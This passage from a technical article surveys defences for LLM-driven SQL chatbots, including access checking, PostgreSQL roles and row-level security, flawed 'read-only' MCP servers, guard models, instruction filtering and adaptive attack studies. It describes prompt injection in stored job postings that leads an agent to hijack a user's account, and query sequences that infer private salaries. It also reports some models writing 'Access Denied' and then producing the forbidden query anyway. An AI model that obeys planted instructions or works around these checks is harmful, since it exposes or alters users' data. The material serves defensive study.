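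In tests with three open models, PCC-SQL never produced a query that broke these rules. A parser check that refused every bad query would also prevent violations, but it would leave more users without a result. With one seven-billion-parameter model, PCC-SQL returned a permitted, working query for 89% of questions, compared with 50% when the rules were only in the prompt. But not all of these queries answered the question, and among questions whose reference query was permitted, the share of correct results fell from 59% to 47%.

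### GROUND: checking against approved definitions

A query can follow every access rule and still calculate the wrong thing. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) describes a system for company reports that compares each query with definitions the company has approved. In the main test, which uses invented car-dealer data, "service revenue", for example, has a fixed formula and covers only completed work for retail customers at active dealers.

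GROUND gives the model these definitions and the user's access rule, then checks the query:

- **Schema:** every table and column exists.
- **Metric:** the query uses the approved formula.
- **Joins:** it connects tables only in approved ways.
- **Grain:** it counts the right unit, so a repair order with three lines counts once.
- **Filters:** it includes every condition that the definition requires.
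- **Security:** it includes the user's access condition and doesn't widen it.
- **Cost:** it has a date filter if the question concerns a period, and doesn't request every column of a large table.

If a check fails, the model receives a list of the errors and can revise the query up to three times. It can also decline to answer.

Pillai compared GROUND with three simpler systems on 100 questions, using Claude Opus 4.8 for all of them:

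| What the model received | Broke the access rule | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| The database schema | 78% | 0% |
| Descriptions of relevant tables | 53% | 0% |
| Approved definitions | 35% | 50% |
| GROUND's definitions, access rule and checks | 0% | 95% |

The first column overstates the effect of the checks. Only GROUND received the access rule, so the other systems could follow it only by chance. Once the model had the rule, it needed to revise its query for only 9 of 82 questions. The test didn't include a system that had the rule but no checks, so it doesn't show how much the checks add.

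The zero is also partly a result of the method, because Pillai used the same checks to score the queries. The checks rely on text patterns as well as the approved definitions, and Pillai acknowledges that they could miss violations in SQL written to evade them. Rewriting the query would be safer for the access condition, since it doesn't require recognising every way of weakening a filter.

Even so, the results suggest that this kind of check is better at enforcing filters and access rules than at catching requests for undefined metrics. With four models and 40 deliberately difficult questions about real vehicle-safety data, GROUND again had no missing filters or access violations. But it sometimes missed requests for figures that the company had never defined. Claude Opus 4.8 invented a formula for year-over-year change in all three runs, and GROUND didn't catch it because that metric wasn't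 on its list of undefined metrics to refuse.

In the main test, GROUND used about five times as many tokens as the schema-only system and took 1.3 times as long. Most of the extra tokens came from putting all the definitions in the prompt.

### A permitted query that reveals Alice's salary

Suppose the job site adds a `profiles` table with each job seeker's name, employer and current salary. Recruiters may read the names and employers, but may use the salaries only to calculate averages. John asks for the average salary of people called Alice, and the model writes:

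```sql
SELECT AVG(salary) FROM profiles WHERE name = 'Alice';
```

This query is a single `SELECT` statement that takes little compute. Its table, columns and function are all permitted, and `salary` appears only inside `AVG()`. But if the site has only one Alice, the query returns her salary.

The site could require every average to cover at least ten people. Checking the syntax tree can't enforce this, because the tree doesn't show how many rows a condition will match, but a newer form of rewriting can. *Data Flow Control* (2026) describes a rewriter that adds rules to the query about which records may contribute to a result, and a minimum group size could be one such rule. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that rules of this kind caused almost no slowdown on a standard set of test queries across five database systems.

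John can get around a minimum group size with two questions. Suppose he asks for the average salary at Alice's company, where 11 people have profiles, and gets 50,000. He then asks for the average of everyone there except Alice, and gets 48,000. Both groups are large enough, but the difference between the totals is Alice's salary:

$$11\times 50{,}000-10\times 48{,}000=70{,}000$$

Both *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* and Wang and colleagues warn about sequences like this, in which each query is acceptable alone but the combination isn't. A checker that examines one query at a time can't detect the problem, because John's second question is harmful only if he already has the answer to the first.

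A single query can sometimes reveal restricted data without mentioning the restricted column. Fei and colleagues give the example of a user who isn't allowed to read the `salary` column but can read `hourly_wage` and `hours_worked`. Multiplying the two gives a good estimate of the salary. To prevent this, whoever writes the policy has to notice the connection between the columns.

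## Enforcing limits inside the database

A query checker protects the job site only if it interprets every query correctly. The database can also apply its own limits. It checks the rights of the account that sent the query and refuses anything beyond them, however the SQL is worded. These limits didn't protect the test site because its chatbot used an account with full access.

### A role with few rights

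PostgreSQL calls an account a role. A new role can't read the site's tables until someone grants it the right, so the developer could create a role for the chatbot and grant only this:

```sql
CREATE ROLE chatbot LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON job_postings TO chatbot;
GRANT SELECT (user_id, name, email) ON users TO chatbot;
```

If the model writes a `DELETE` or `DROP` statement, PostgreSQL returns an error. It does the same if a query uses `phone_number` at all, even in a condition, so nobody has to write a parser that finds every such use. However, `SELECT *` now fails on `users`. PostgreSQL's documentation page *Row Security Policies* has an example in which a user asks for a whole table and gets "permission denied", then names the permitted columns and gets her rows. The schema in the model's prompt should therefore list only the columns the role can read.

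The role's limits normally also apply to functions called inside a `SELECT`, because PostgreSQL runs them with the caller's rights. Developers can make a function run with its owner's rights instead, so the site should stop the chatbot's role from calling any such function it doesn't need.

Many products rely on read-only transactions instead of limited rights. A transaction is a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. In a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses commands such as `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DROP` and `GRANT`. But PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* calls this restriction a "high-level notion of read-only" that doesn't prevent all writes to disk, and its list of forbidden commands doesn't include copying data out of the database.

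A site can make read-only the default for a role, but a session can override that default for any transaction. The setting therefore protects well against accidents but only weakly against an attacker who can influence the SQL. A session can't, however, give itself a right that its role lacks. The site could also connect the chatbot to a hot standby, a live copy of the database that accepts no changes to its tables regardless of the settings.

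### Views that fix the question in advance

PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* explains that a role can read a view (a saved query) without any right to the table behind it, because PostgreSQL normally checks the view owner's rights to that table instead.

This helps with salaries. John could work out Alice's salary by asking for her company's average with and without her. The site could instead remove recruiters' access to the `salary` column and let them read this view:

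```sql
CREATE VIEW company_salaries WITH (security_barrier) AS
SELECT employer, AVG(salary) AS average_salary
FROM profiles
GROUP BY employer
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 10;
```

John can still see that the average salary at Alice's company is 50,000, but he can't choose who belongs to the group. He could compare the figures over time, though. If Alice deletes her profile and the average for the other ten people is 48,000, the same subtraction as before gives him her salary.

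CYBERTEC's *View permissions and row-level security in PostgreSQL* warns that a view used for security is safe only with the `security_barrier` option. Without it, PostgreSQL may run a function from the user's query on rows that the view's condition would have removed, and the function could reveal them.

### Row-level security needs Alice's identity

Row-level security can let Alice read her own email address but not John's, which column rights can't do because both addresses are in the same column. It uses a policy, a condition that PostgreSQL tests on each row. The simplest policy for a `users` table compares the name in the row with `current_user`, the role running the query. If Alice has her own role and a model-written query selects everyone's email address under that role, the database returns only hers.

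PostgreSQL checks the row-level security policy before the query's own conditions, except that certain functions known not to leak information may run first. An always-true condition like TrojanSQL's therefore can't reveal rows that the policy hides. The database applies the policy wherever a sensitive table occurs, so protection doesn't depend on a query rewriter finding every mention of the table. If a developer turns on row-level security and forgets to write a policy, ordinary roles see no rows.

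All this fails if every user's questions go through one shared account. The role is then `chatbot` for Alice, John and everybody else, so the policy matches nobody's row. To make the chatbot work, a developer may let the account read all rows, which leaves only the prompt or the site's own code to stop users from reading each other's data.

Giving each user a database role solves the problem but is awkward for a public site with thousands of users. The site can instead keep one account and pass the user's ID with each query. The policy would be:

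```sql
ALTER TABLE users ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_row ON users
  USING (user_id = current_setting('app.user_id')::int);
```

When Alice asks a question, the steps are:

1. The site's code takes her ID, 5, from her login session.
2. It opens a transaction and sets `app.user_id` to 5 for that transaction only.
3. It sends the model's query, and PostgreSQL returns only the rows that belong to user 5.
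4. It closes the transaction, and the setting disappears.

Alice can tell the chatbot that she is user 2, but neither her message nor the model supplies the ID. When Pedro and colleagues put the rule in the prompt instead, the same attack worked in all 20 runs.

Step 2 is easy to get wrong. Vivek (2026), in *MCP Servers for SQL*, describes the `SET` command as a common source of leaks because its effect lasts for the whole database session. Sites usually share a pool of open connections among their users, so John's query could run on a connection that still has Alice's ID. The effect of `SET LOCAL` lasts only one transaction. Vivek founded a company that sells protected database access, but the difference between the two commands is standard PostgreSQL behaviour.

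With a shared account, the model's SQL could also change a setting like `app.user_id`, either in a separate statement or through a function, because an ordinary role can change such settings. The site therefore still needs a query checker that allows only one `SELECT` statement and a short list of functions. Logging in with a separate role for each user avoids this problem.

### Accounts that the policies don't restrict

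Superusers and roles with the `BYPASSRLS` attribute skip row-level security, as the coding assistant's account did in the Supabase case. A table's owner normally skips it too, which is easy to miss because a small site may use one account to create its tables and do everything else. `FORCE ROW LEVEL SECURITY` makes the owner subject to the policies.

Views can create the same gap. If an exempt role owns a view of `users`, the view can return rows that the policy would hide. A developer can prevent this with the `security_invoker` option, which makes PostgreSQL check the rights of the role running the query.

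When a table has multiple policies, PostgreSQL by default shows a row if any one of them allows it, so an extra policy can only widen access. A developer who wants to narrow access has to mark the policy as restrictive.

Some information can leak even when the policies work. PostgreSQL ignores them when it checks that a value is unique, so someone who is allowed to add a user could learn from an error message that an email address is already registered. Bugs in the database software can also leak data. Bytebase describes one, fixed in 2019, that exposed hidden values through the statistics PostgreSQL collects to plan queries.

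Like query rewriting, row-level security can make a total wrong, because the database counts only the rows that Alice may see. PostgreSQL has a setting that produces an error instead of silently leaving rows out. Its documentation suggests this for backups, where missing rows could be disastrous. For the chatbot, a view that returns only the total would be more useful.

### Time and row limits

PostgreSQL can stop any statement that runs longer than a set time. According to the settings guide postgresqlco.nf, this limit is off by default and applies to each statement separately, and an ordinary session can change it. The limit works well against accidentally slow queries, but SQL that can change settings can remove it.

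PostgreSQL has no similar setting for the number of rows in a result, so the site's code has to add a `LIMIT` to the query. This restricts how much data one query can leak, though an attacker can ask again. It may do little to reduce the database's work, since a query that averages ten million salaries reads all of them but returns a single row.

### When software in front of the database does the enforcing

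Several released MCP servers were advertised as read-only but enforced that limit in their own code. Anthropic's reference server for PostgreSQL started a read-only transaction, ran whatever SQL the model had sent, then rolled the transaction back. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) explains that this failed because the database driver accepted several statements in one string, so the string could end the read-only transaction and continue with statements that changed data. An attacker could get a chatbot to send such a string by asking it to.

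The fix sends the query as a prepared statement. Developers normally use prepared statements to keep values separate from SQL, but this fix relies on PostgreSQL allowing only one statement in each. The corrected code also closes the connection after every call. A role with few rights would have blocked the unauthorised writes, but it would not have protected users who shared a connection. One user could, for example, set the time limit so short that the others' queries failed.

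A researcher reported the flaw in November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog found it independently and sent Anthropic a patch in April 2025. Zed Industries fixed its own version that month. Anthropic corrected the source code on 29 May and archived the project the same day, but didn't update the published package. When Datadog wrote about the flaw in August, people and automated systems were still downloading the vulnerable package about 21,000 times a week. Download counts don't show how many sites used the package or what rights they gave it.

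Other servers inspected the SQL, but not thoroughly enough. OSV, a public vulnerability database, has entries for a server from ExecuteAutomation (*GHSA-65hm-pwj5-73pw*, 2025) and for ProxySQL, which passes queries between applications and databases (*CVE-2026-48774*). In research presented in 2026, Akamai used an automated tool to review about 300 official MCP servers and described flaws in three, including those for the Apache Doris and Apache Pinot databases.

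| Server | What it checked | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| ExecuteAutomation | Whether the text began with `SELECT` | Later statements, and functions with side effects |
| ProxySQL | The first word, and a list of forbidden text | Later statements that weren't on the list |
| Apache Doris | The first part of the query | The rest, and a database name that the code added in front |
| Apache Pinot | Whether the text began with `SELECT` | Everything after that, and who was asking |

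The Pinot server had no login when it ran over HTTP, so anyone who could reach it could query the database. Its developers later added an optional login. The third server in Akamai's report, from Alibaba, let anyone search a collection of table descriptions. Limiting database rights wouldn't prevent that, because the descriptions were in a separate index. Alibaba decided not to fix the problem.

The same kinds of mistake appear in a larger set of products. Vivek reports that in July 2026 the penetration tester Maximilian Hildebrand found ways around read-only mode in 14 SQL servers, including the official one for MariaDB. The causes were incomplete blocklists, checks that let extra statements through, and code that pasted a tool's inputs straight into the SQL. In at least one case, on PostgreSQL, Hildebrand chained these flaws to run code on the database's machine.

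Amazon's AWS Labs used a forbid list in its PostgreSQL server, and two bulletins in September 2026 described inputs that the list missed. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-85787* (2026), an attacker could change data despite the read-only mode by placing SQL in content that a legitimate user's assistant then processed. AWS's *CVE-2026-87911* (2026) describes a more serious flaw that let SQL run commands on the machine hosting the database. Version 1.1.7 fixed both flaws.

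The second flaw worked only if the site managed its own PostgreSQL server and had connected the assistant as a superuser or with a special right to run programs. With an ordinary role, the same faulty software could not have run those commands. Both bulletins call a role with minimal rights the strongest control. For read-only use, AWS recommends granting only the rights to connect, use the necessary schemas and run `SELECT`, and keeping the forbid list as a second layer.

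Microsoft (2026) takes a narrower approach in its SQL MCP Server. A developer lists the tables, views and stored procedures that the server may offer, and each user's role determines which of them the model can use and how. This leaves much less SQL to check, but the protection still depends on the server's code applying the rules correctly.

### Models as enforcers of access rules

*Role-Conditioned Refusals* tested whether a language model could apply the access rules itself. The researchers gave every database in their versions of Spider and BIRD four roles. One could read everything, one only some tables, one only some columns of each table, and one very little. This produced about 19,600 test cases for Spider and 35,800 for BIRD. A program determined the correct decision in each case by checking whether the role could read the data the question needed.

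The study compared three designs. In the first, one model received the question and the access policy and either wrote the SQL or refused. In the second, one model wrote the SQL and GPT-4o-mini checked it against the policy. In the third, the researchers fine-tuned a model on examples of correct answers and refusals from Spider. The table gives the F1 score for refusals, which combines the share of refusals that were justified with the share of forbidden questions that the system refused.

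| System | Spider | BIRD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with a separate check | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B alone | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-7B, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.93 | 0.66 |

Much of Mistral-7B's improvement came from having a better model check its queries. When Mistral-7B checked its own, it scored only 0.66 on Spider. Fine-tuning worked best on databases like those in the training data but carried over poorly to BIRD. Some smaller models also wrote "Access Denied" and then produced the forbidden query anyway, which would be dangerous if the site's code ran any SQL it found in the reply.

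Longer policies caused more errors. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote and checked queries for BIRD, the F1 score fell from 0.90 for policies of about 2,700 characters to 0.69 for those of about 22,700. The paper reports that the share of queries wrongly permitted rose from 5.5% to 33%, which conflicts with its claim that the system refused 97% of forbidden questions under the long policies. The figures would agree if wrongly permitted and wrongly refused queries were swapped in one of the measures. Either way, about a third of the decisions under long policies were wrong, but it is unclear how many would have leaked data.

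The models date from late 2023 to early 2025, and current ones would probably do better. But the questions were easier than a real attack, since none was written to trick the model. The policies were SQL `GRANT` statements, which PostgreSQL can enforce directly, however many there are. A model could still be useful for explaining a refusal to Alice in plain language.

### Harm within Alice's permissions

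Permissions control who can read a row but don't check whether its contents are true, so they can't stop John's false claim that there are no other jobs from reaching Alice.

Row-level security also might not stop John from taking over Alice's account. In the multi-step attack, his text makes her agent replace her email address with his. If the site lets users update their own details through the chatbot, the policy allows this change because the agent is updating Alice's row with Alice's rights. Revoking the agent's right to update `users` would stop the attack, but Alice would then have to change her address somewhere else on the site.

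Data can still leak through a read-only role. Supabase calls prompt injection the main concern even in read-only mode, because planted text can make a model reveal data that the user is allowed to see. If Alice were a recruiter, the database would let her agent read many candidates' details, and the agent could then follow John's instructions to include them in a message to him.

Under the rule David C quotes, an agent that has read John's job description should have only John's rights. But the database connection still has Alice's rights, and PostgreSQL has no record of whose text led the model to write the next query.

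## Screening query results and controlling where they flow

After a query passes the checks and the database runs it, the rows come back to the site's code. They may include John's job description, which Alice was allowed to fetch. His text can't influence the model until the code adds the rows to the prompt, so the site can still inspect the rows, change them or keep them away from the model.

### A second model that inspects the rows

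LangShield's second model, which Pedro and colleagues call an LLM guard, checks whether query results contain an attack. It has no access to the database. If it returns "True", LangShield stops before the main model receives the rows, and the site can show Alice an error message. If it returns "False", the rows go into the prompt as usual.

Pedro and colleagues built three versions of the guard. The simplest receives only the rows. The second also receives the user's question, and the third must also write a sentence of reasoning about the rows before it decides. They tested all three on 60 attacks that the two hired analysts had written for stored text, and compared them with Rebuff, an open-source prompt injection detector.

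| Detector | Detected with GPT-3.5 | Detected with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard with the rows only | 55% | 98% |
| Guard with the rows and the question | 88% | 95% |
| Guard with the rows, the question and written reasoning | 100% | 93% |
| Rebuff | 78% | 80% |

Including the question helped GPT-3.5 a lot, perhaps because an order to change an email address stands out more when the guard's prompt shows that Alice asked about jobs. GPT-4 did well without it. Its detection rate fell slightly with each addition, but the drop from 98% to 93% is only three attacks, which could easily be chance.

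Rebuff checks text with a language model, a search for known patterns, and a comparison with the embeddings of past attacks. Pedro and colleagues suggest two reasons for its lower score. Its prompt doesn't mention SQL, so the model isn't told to check for this kind of attack. The embedding comparison also works less well on query results because the planted text is mixed with the contents of other rows, which makes the result less similar to any stored attack.

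The version with written reasoning, running on GPT-3.5, then caught all but five of 1,120 attacks (99.55%). A model generated many of these attacks by expanding the analysts' collection, so they probably contain far fewer than 1,120 distinct ideas. The guard also flagged none of 150 harmless query results that GPT-4 had made up for the test. This result is encouraging but not very precise, since a guard that wrongly flags 2% of harmless results would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 150.

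All these results come from models released in 2023. The analysts wrote the attacks for applications without a guard, so the attacks weren't designed to get past one. Pedro and colleagues list targeted attacks among the guard's main limitations. The guard is itself a language model that reads John's text, so John can aim part of that text at the guard.

### A small classifier in front

The guard is by far the slowest part of LangShield because it adds another call to a language model. To save time, Pedro and colleagues first run a small classifier, a version of the DeBERTa model trained on examples of prompt injection. If the classifier flags the rows, LangShield accepts that classification and skips the guard. Otherwise, the guard inspects them.

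Without the classifier, checking the 60 attacks took 147.3 seconds. It took 67.5 seconds when the classifier received each query result as a single text, and 64.2 seconds when it received one row at a time. Detection stayed at 100%, with no false positives among the 150 harmless results.

This saving would largely disappear in normal use. The classifier saves time only when it flags a result, and every result in the timing test contained an attack. When Alice's results are harmless, the guard has to run anyway, so the classifier adds a little to her wait.

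The classifier can also add false positives, because the guard cannot overrule it. The classifier is an earlier version of ProtectAI v2, and v2 flagged two-thirds of harmless database results in Liu's tests. The earlier version did much better on LangShield's 150 invented results, but real records could be harder to classify.

Stopping the answer also gives John some of what he wanted. Alice gets an error message instead of his false claim, but she still sees no jobs. The same happens to anyone else whose question fetches his row. Since the classifier can already examine rows one at a time, a site could drop John's row and keep the rest.

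### Removing the instruction and keeping the record

*CommandSans* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2025) removes even less, deleting only the words that address an AI system. A small model flags the tokens in a tool's output that belong to such instructions, and the program removes them. If John's description asks applicants to email a CV, the request stays because it is meant for people, but a sentence telling an assistant to change Alice's email address should be removed.

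This avoids the need to judge whether an instruction is malicious. It also makes training data easier to find, since Das and colleagues could use 4,000 ordinary examples in which GPT-4 had marked the text addressed to an AI. They chose a type of model that labels text but can't follow instructions, though planted text may still cause it to label text incorrectly. A second version, CommandSans*, was also trained on 5,431 artificial tool outputs containing attacks, with random characters and formatting tags added.

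Das and colleagues tested both versions on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools such as email and online banking while attackers plant instructions in the data. The table gives the results for CommandSans*.

| Agent's model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CommandSans* | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, CommandSans* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
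| GPT-4o | 34.7% | 3.5% | 69.1% | 77.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 0.7% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 0.8% | 79.4% | 74.2% |

The benchmark has only 97 tasks, so a change of four or five percentage points in task completion is four or five tasks. For comparison, a detector that blocked any suspicious output stopped every attack, but agents using it completed only 7–9% of their tasks when not under attack.

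The results on tables are the most relevant to a job site. In the BIPIA benchmark's questions about tables, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 63% of the time with no defence, 11% with the original CommandSans and 45% with CommandSans*. CommandSans*, the version with more training, did better than the original on AgentDojo but much worse here. Das and colleagues attribute the weaker results on structured data to training data that didn't match it closely. A site would need to test both versions on its own records.

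Das and colleagues also invited human experts to attack an email agent protected by the original CommandSans. The attackers had the source code but not the trained model, and the interface showed them which words the system removed. Of 360 submissions, 2.8% succeeded, compared with 34.4% without the defence. The successful attackers either broke up key words with punctuation, which the later CommandSans* handles, or presented the order as a compliance rule from a third party. Only one submission succeeded the second way, but Das and colleagues accept it as a limit of any method that looks for instructions.

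Deleting words can also damage a record. On another benchmark, the cleaned text exactly matched the original, attack-free text in 82% of cases. In the rest, the system had left part of the attack in place or deleted legitimate text.

A filter that removes instructions will usually leave false statements in place. In tests on computer code, CommandSans removed the planted instructions but left the harmful code that came with them. It might likewise delete John's order to ignore the other postings but leave his claim that there are no others.

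### An agent that never reads the rows

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* treats all such filters as heuristics that make attacks harder but can't guarantee to stop every one. It instead recommends building agents so that untrusted text, once a model has read it, cannot trigger any consequential action. One of its case studies is an SQL agent that also writes Python code to analyse and chart the results.

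Instead of reading each result before its next step, the model does all its work before anyone fetches the data. Suppose Alice asks for a chart of average salaries by city:

1. The model receives her question and the schema.
2. It writes an SQL query and a Python program that will draw the chart.
3. The database runs the query and gives the rows to the program.
4. The program draws the chart, and the site shows it to Alice.

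The program may handle John's description along with other data, but no model reads it, so none can follow his instructions, however cleverly he words them and whichever model the site uses. But the site also has to keep his text out of step 1, including out of any example values in the schema description.

The agent can no longer learn from its results. If Alice's query returns nothing because the database stores "London, UK" instead of "London", the model can't notice and try again. It also can't judge whether the data answers her question. It can still write a single query, analyse the rows with code and draw a chart, which is enough for many questions about salaries and locations. But it can't summarise job descriptions or work out which ones sound suitable for a beginner, because those tasks require reading them.

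A malicious user's question may still lead the model to write harmful Python, so the paper recommends running the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the connections it needs. The sandbox doesn't stop the program from showing private data in its output, so protecting that data depends on the limits on the query and the database account. The site should also display John's text as plain text, since a link or an image address in it could send data elsewhere.

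The paper's map-reduce pattern could also restore some of the lost usefulness. A separate model with no tools reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Ordinary code can then combine the answers. If Alice wants jobs that allow home working, a separate model could check each posting, so John's text could affect only the answer for his own job. He could still lie about that job, and the site would need a model call for every row.

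### Database rules on what may enter a prompt

An agent that reads no rows at all is a blunt solution when most of the database is harmless. Data flow control lets a site be more selective by having the database enforce rules about which stored records may contribute to a result. The version in *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* includes a rule against prompt injection. Every table gets a column called `sanitized`, which is false by default for anything written by a user or an agent. It becomes true once the record has passed some check, such as a review by a person. If $Q(D)$ is the result of a query on the database $D$, and $v\rightsquigarrow o$ means that the stored record $v$ contributed to the result row $o$, the rule is

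$$\forall o\in Q(D),\ \forall v\in D:\quad (v\rightsquigarrow o)\Rightarrow \mathrm{Sanitized}(v)$$

The system enforces this by rewriting the query. When Alice asks for average salaries by city, the database would run something like this:

```sql
SELECT location, AVG(salary) FROM job_postings
GROUP BY location
HAVING bool_and(sanitized);
```

The last line keeps a city only if every posting that contributed to its average has passed the check, so one unchecked posting in London removes London from the answer. This is stricter than necessary, because an average salary is a number and can't carry John's instructions.

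For a rule this simple, row-level security could have a similar effect by hiding unchecked rows from the chatbot's role, but averages would then exclude those rows without warning. Data flow control is more useful for rules about which data can be combined and where it can go. For instance, it can forbid a query from joining two tables unless a consent record exists, or allow a record to appear in one table but not in another.

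Either way, the database can enforce the label but can't verify it. If the site sets `sanitized` to true whenever a classifier finds nothing suspicious, any attack the classifier misses will also pass the database rule. Labels based on who wrote a record, such as staff or the public, don't have this weakness, but they would exclude nearly all the job descriptions.

The paper tested only the speed of an early prototype. The later system in *Data Flow Control* is open source. It stays fast by evaluating each rule as part of the query, whereas recording where every result came from and checking afterwards can make a query up to 10,000 times slower. The system checks one query at a time and doesn't yet cover some kinds of SQL, including recursive queries. *Data Flow Control* mentions prompt injection only as a possible use and doesn't test the system against attacks.

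### Following the data into the agent's next action

The attack in which John takes over Alice's account takes more than one query. The agent reads John's row, then writes his email address into Alice's record. Her permissions allow that change, and PostgreSQL doesn't record whose text prompted it.

*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) extends data flow control to cover this kind of sequence. The system stores everything the agent receives and does as rows in tables. It treats each new action as a proposed row and compares its values with the records the agent has already received. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to reorder a shirt. While fetching a verification code from the user's email, the agent reads an advertisement containing an instruction to buy diet pills too. The pill purchase looks valid, but the system blocks it because a rule requires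 the product to come from the user's order history.

The job site could have a rule that any new email address must appear in Alice's own message. John's address would fail the check because the agent got it from a job posting, even if the site hadn't identified his text as an attack.

When an action breaks a rule, the system sends the agent that rule and the place to find permitted values. Summers and colleagues measured how much this helps on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark related to AgentDojo, using the open model Qwen3 235B. All three responses below reduced the attack success rate to about zero.

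| Response to a broken rule | Change in tasks completed, compared with no defence |
|---|---|
| End the task | −36.2% |
| Allow another try, with a general warning | −10.5% |
| Allow another try, with the rule and permitted sources | +6.5% |

With the specific message, the agent completed 61% of its tasks and no attack succeeded. Of nine other defences, six stopped most attacks but also stopped many legitimate tasks, and three left attack success and task completion close to their undefended levels. Across four benchmarks, the new system reduced attack success from 30–74% to 0.2–14%.

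These results don't show that the rules would work as well without a detector. In AgentDyn, the information the agent needs and the attacker's instruction are often in the same document, so the rules can't require the information to come from a trustworthy source. In those cases, the system uses a language model to check whether the text contains instructions to the agent. That check can fail in the same ways as LangShield's guard.

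The rules also have to be correct. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote most of them from a few examples the researchers had corrected by hand. On AgentDojo, overly strict rules stopped one model from completing tasks it had previously managed. The attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn all came from a single fixed template. Summers and colleagues left data flows inside tools and harm that builds up over several steps to future work.

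### When the attacker adapts

Tests with fixed attacks have repeatedly made weak defences look strong. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences with attacks designed for them, most more than 90% of the time. The original evaluations of many of these defences had reported attack success near zero. The defences included detectors and methods that mark outside text or repeat the user's request after it. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes another study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) reports that DataSentinel, a trained detector, failed every time in one such test.

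Current models are harder to fool but not immune. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026), the most resistant model, Gemini 4 Argon, withstood 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget tested.

A model that can recognise an attack may still follow it. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on prompt injections in web pages, most of them taken from real sites. Some models identified an injection when asked to look for it, then followed the same injection while carrying out a task. Even the best model used as a detector in this way flagged about 14–15% of harmless pages. The rate on database rows could be quite different.

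Checks in ordinary code have done better so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacking agent that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets from a model. It tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was a program that checked each reply before the user received it, and it let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

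A job site could use a similar program to compare each email address in a reply with those Alice may see. This check is easier for exact values than for information a model can paraphrase, such as the reason a candidate left a job.

Narisetty and colleagues ran their own adaptive test on Progent, a system that checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. With a small open model, Progent reduced the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then disguised the attacks as harmless, approved steps to try to get them past the model that updates Progent's rules. The rate fell to 2.6%, possibly because the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They tried only one type of adaptive attack and don't consider the result proof that such rules are safe. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

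The loss of usefulness is a general problem. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, reviewed 41 papers on defences and judged that 34 of the methods couldn't handle tasks where the agent's next step properly depends on what it reads. They then tested eight defences on such tasks with GPT-4o-mini, and none combined strong protection, high usefulness and a short delay. Several blocked nearly all attempts to make the agent use a forbidden tool but did little when the planted text changed a value the agent was supposed to read, such as an account number, or led it to a wrong conclusion from the data.

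## Monitoring a running system and tracing an attack to its source

Suppose Alice complains that the chatbot told her only one employer on the site allows working from home, and she knows of another. No filter raised an alarm. The site's operators now have to find out whether someone planted the claim, which text contained it and who else received it. They need records from the time of the answer, because the knowledge base may have changed since and the model may answer differently if they ask again.

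### What to log for each answer

| Record | What it lets the operators do |
|---|---|
| The user and session, taken from the login | Connect requests that all pass through one database account |
| The question | Find other users who asked something similar |
| Every retrieved passage or row, with its version and author | Find the text that could have caused the answer, and the account that wrote it |
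| The full prompt | Separate what the retriever found from what the model received |
| Every generated query, including refused ones | Detect probing and follow an agent's steps in order |
| The rows returned and any changes made | Work out what leaked and what to restore |
| The answer | Match it to the complaint |

The site's code has to keep this log, because a shared database account hides which user made each query. The log also has to preserve the order of events, so that operators can see that the agent read John's posting before it replaced Alice's email address.

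*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) records the ranked list of passages, which ones reached the prompt and in what position, and the complete prompt and answer. This takes no extra model calls. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) estimates that a more compact audit log takes about 2 milliseconds and 1 kilobyte per question. A kilobyte won't hold five passages, so a site that logs only their identifiers must also keep old versions of its documents.

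The log will contain private data and attackers' text. If an operator asks a language model to summarise it, the model will also receive any instructions in that text.

### Leaks that no single query reveals

Some attacks are visible only in a sequence of requests, like the two averages that revealed Alice's salary. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for the total tax paid in all regions, then for the total in all regions except North, which has a single taxpayer. The difference is what that taxpayer paid.

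Wang and colleagues tried such reconstructions on their six data agents. When the attacker asked the questions one at a time, the attack succeeded in 8–44% of tests on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and none on Databricks. When the attacker instead set one broad task and the agent planned the queries, the attack succeeded in 20–40% of tests on the open-source systems, 12% on BigQuery and 4% on Databricks. Monitoring only users' questions would turn up nothing unusual in the second case, because the revealing sequence is in the agent's queries.

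A minimum group size helps only if the site also applies it to the differences between queries. The tax totals differ by one person, so a monitor that remembers which records contributed to each answer could refuse the second total. Comparing queries in pairs isn't enough, though. Suppose $G$ and $H$ are separate groups of ten people, and John gets three totals:

$$T(\text{Alice}+G)=470{,}000,\quad T(\text{Alice}+H)=570{,}000,\quad T(G+H)=900{,}000$$

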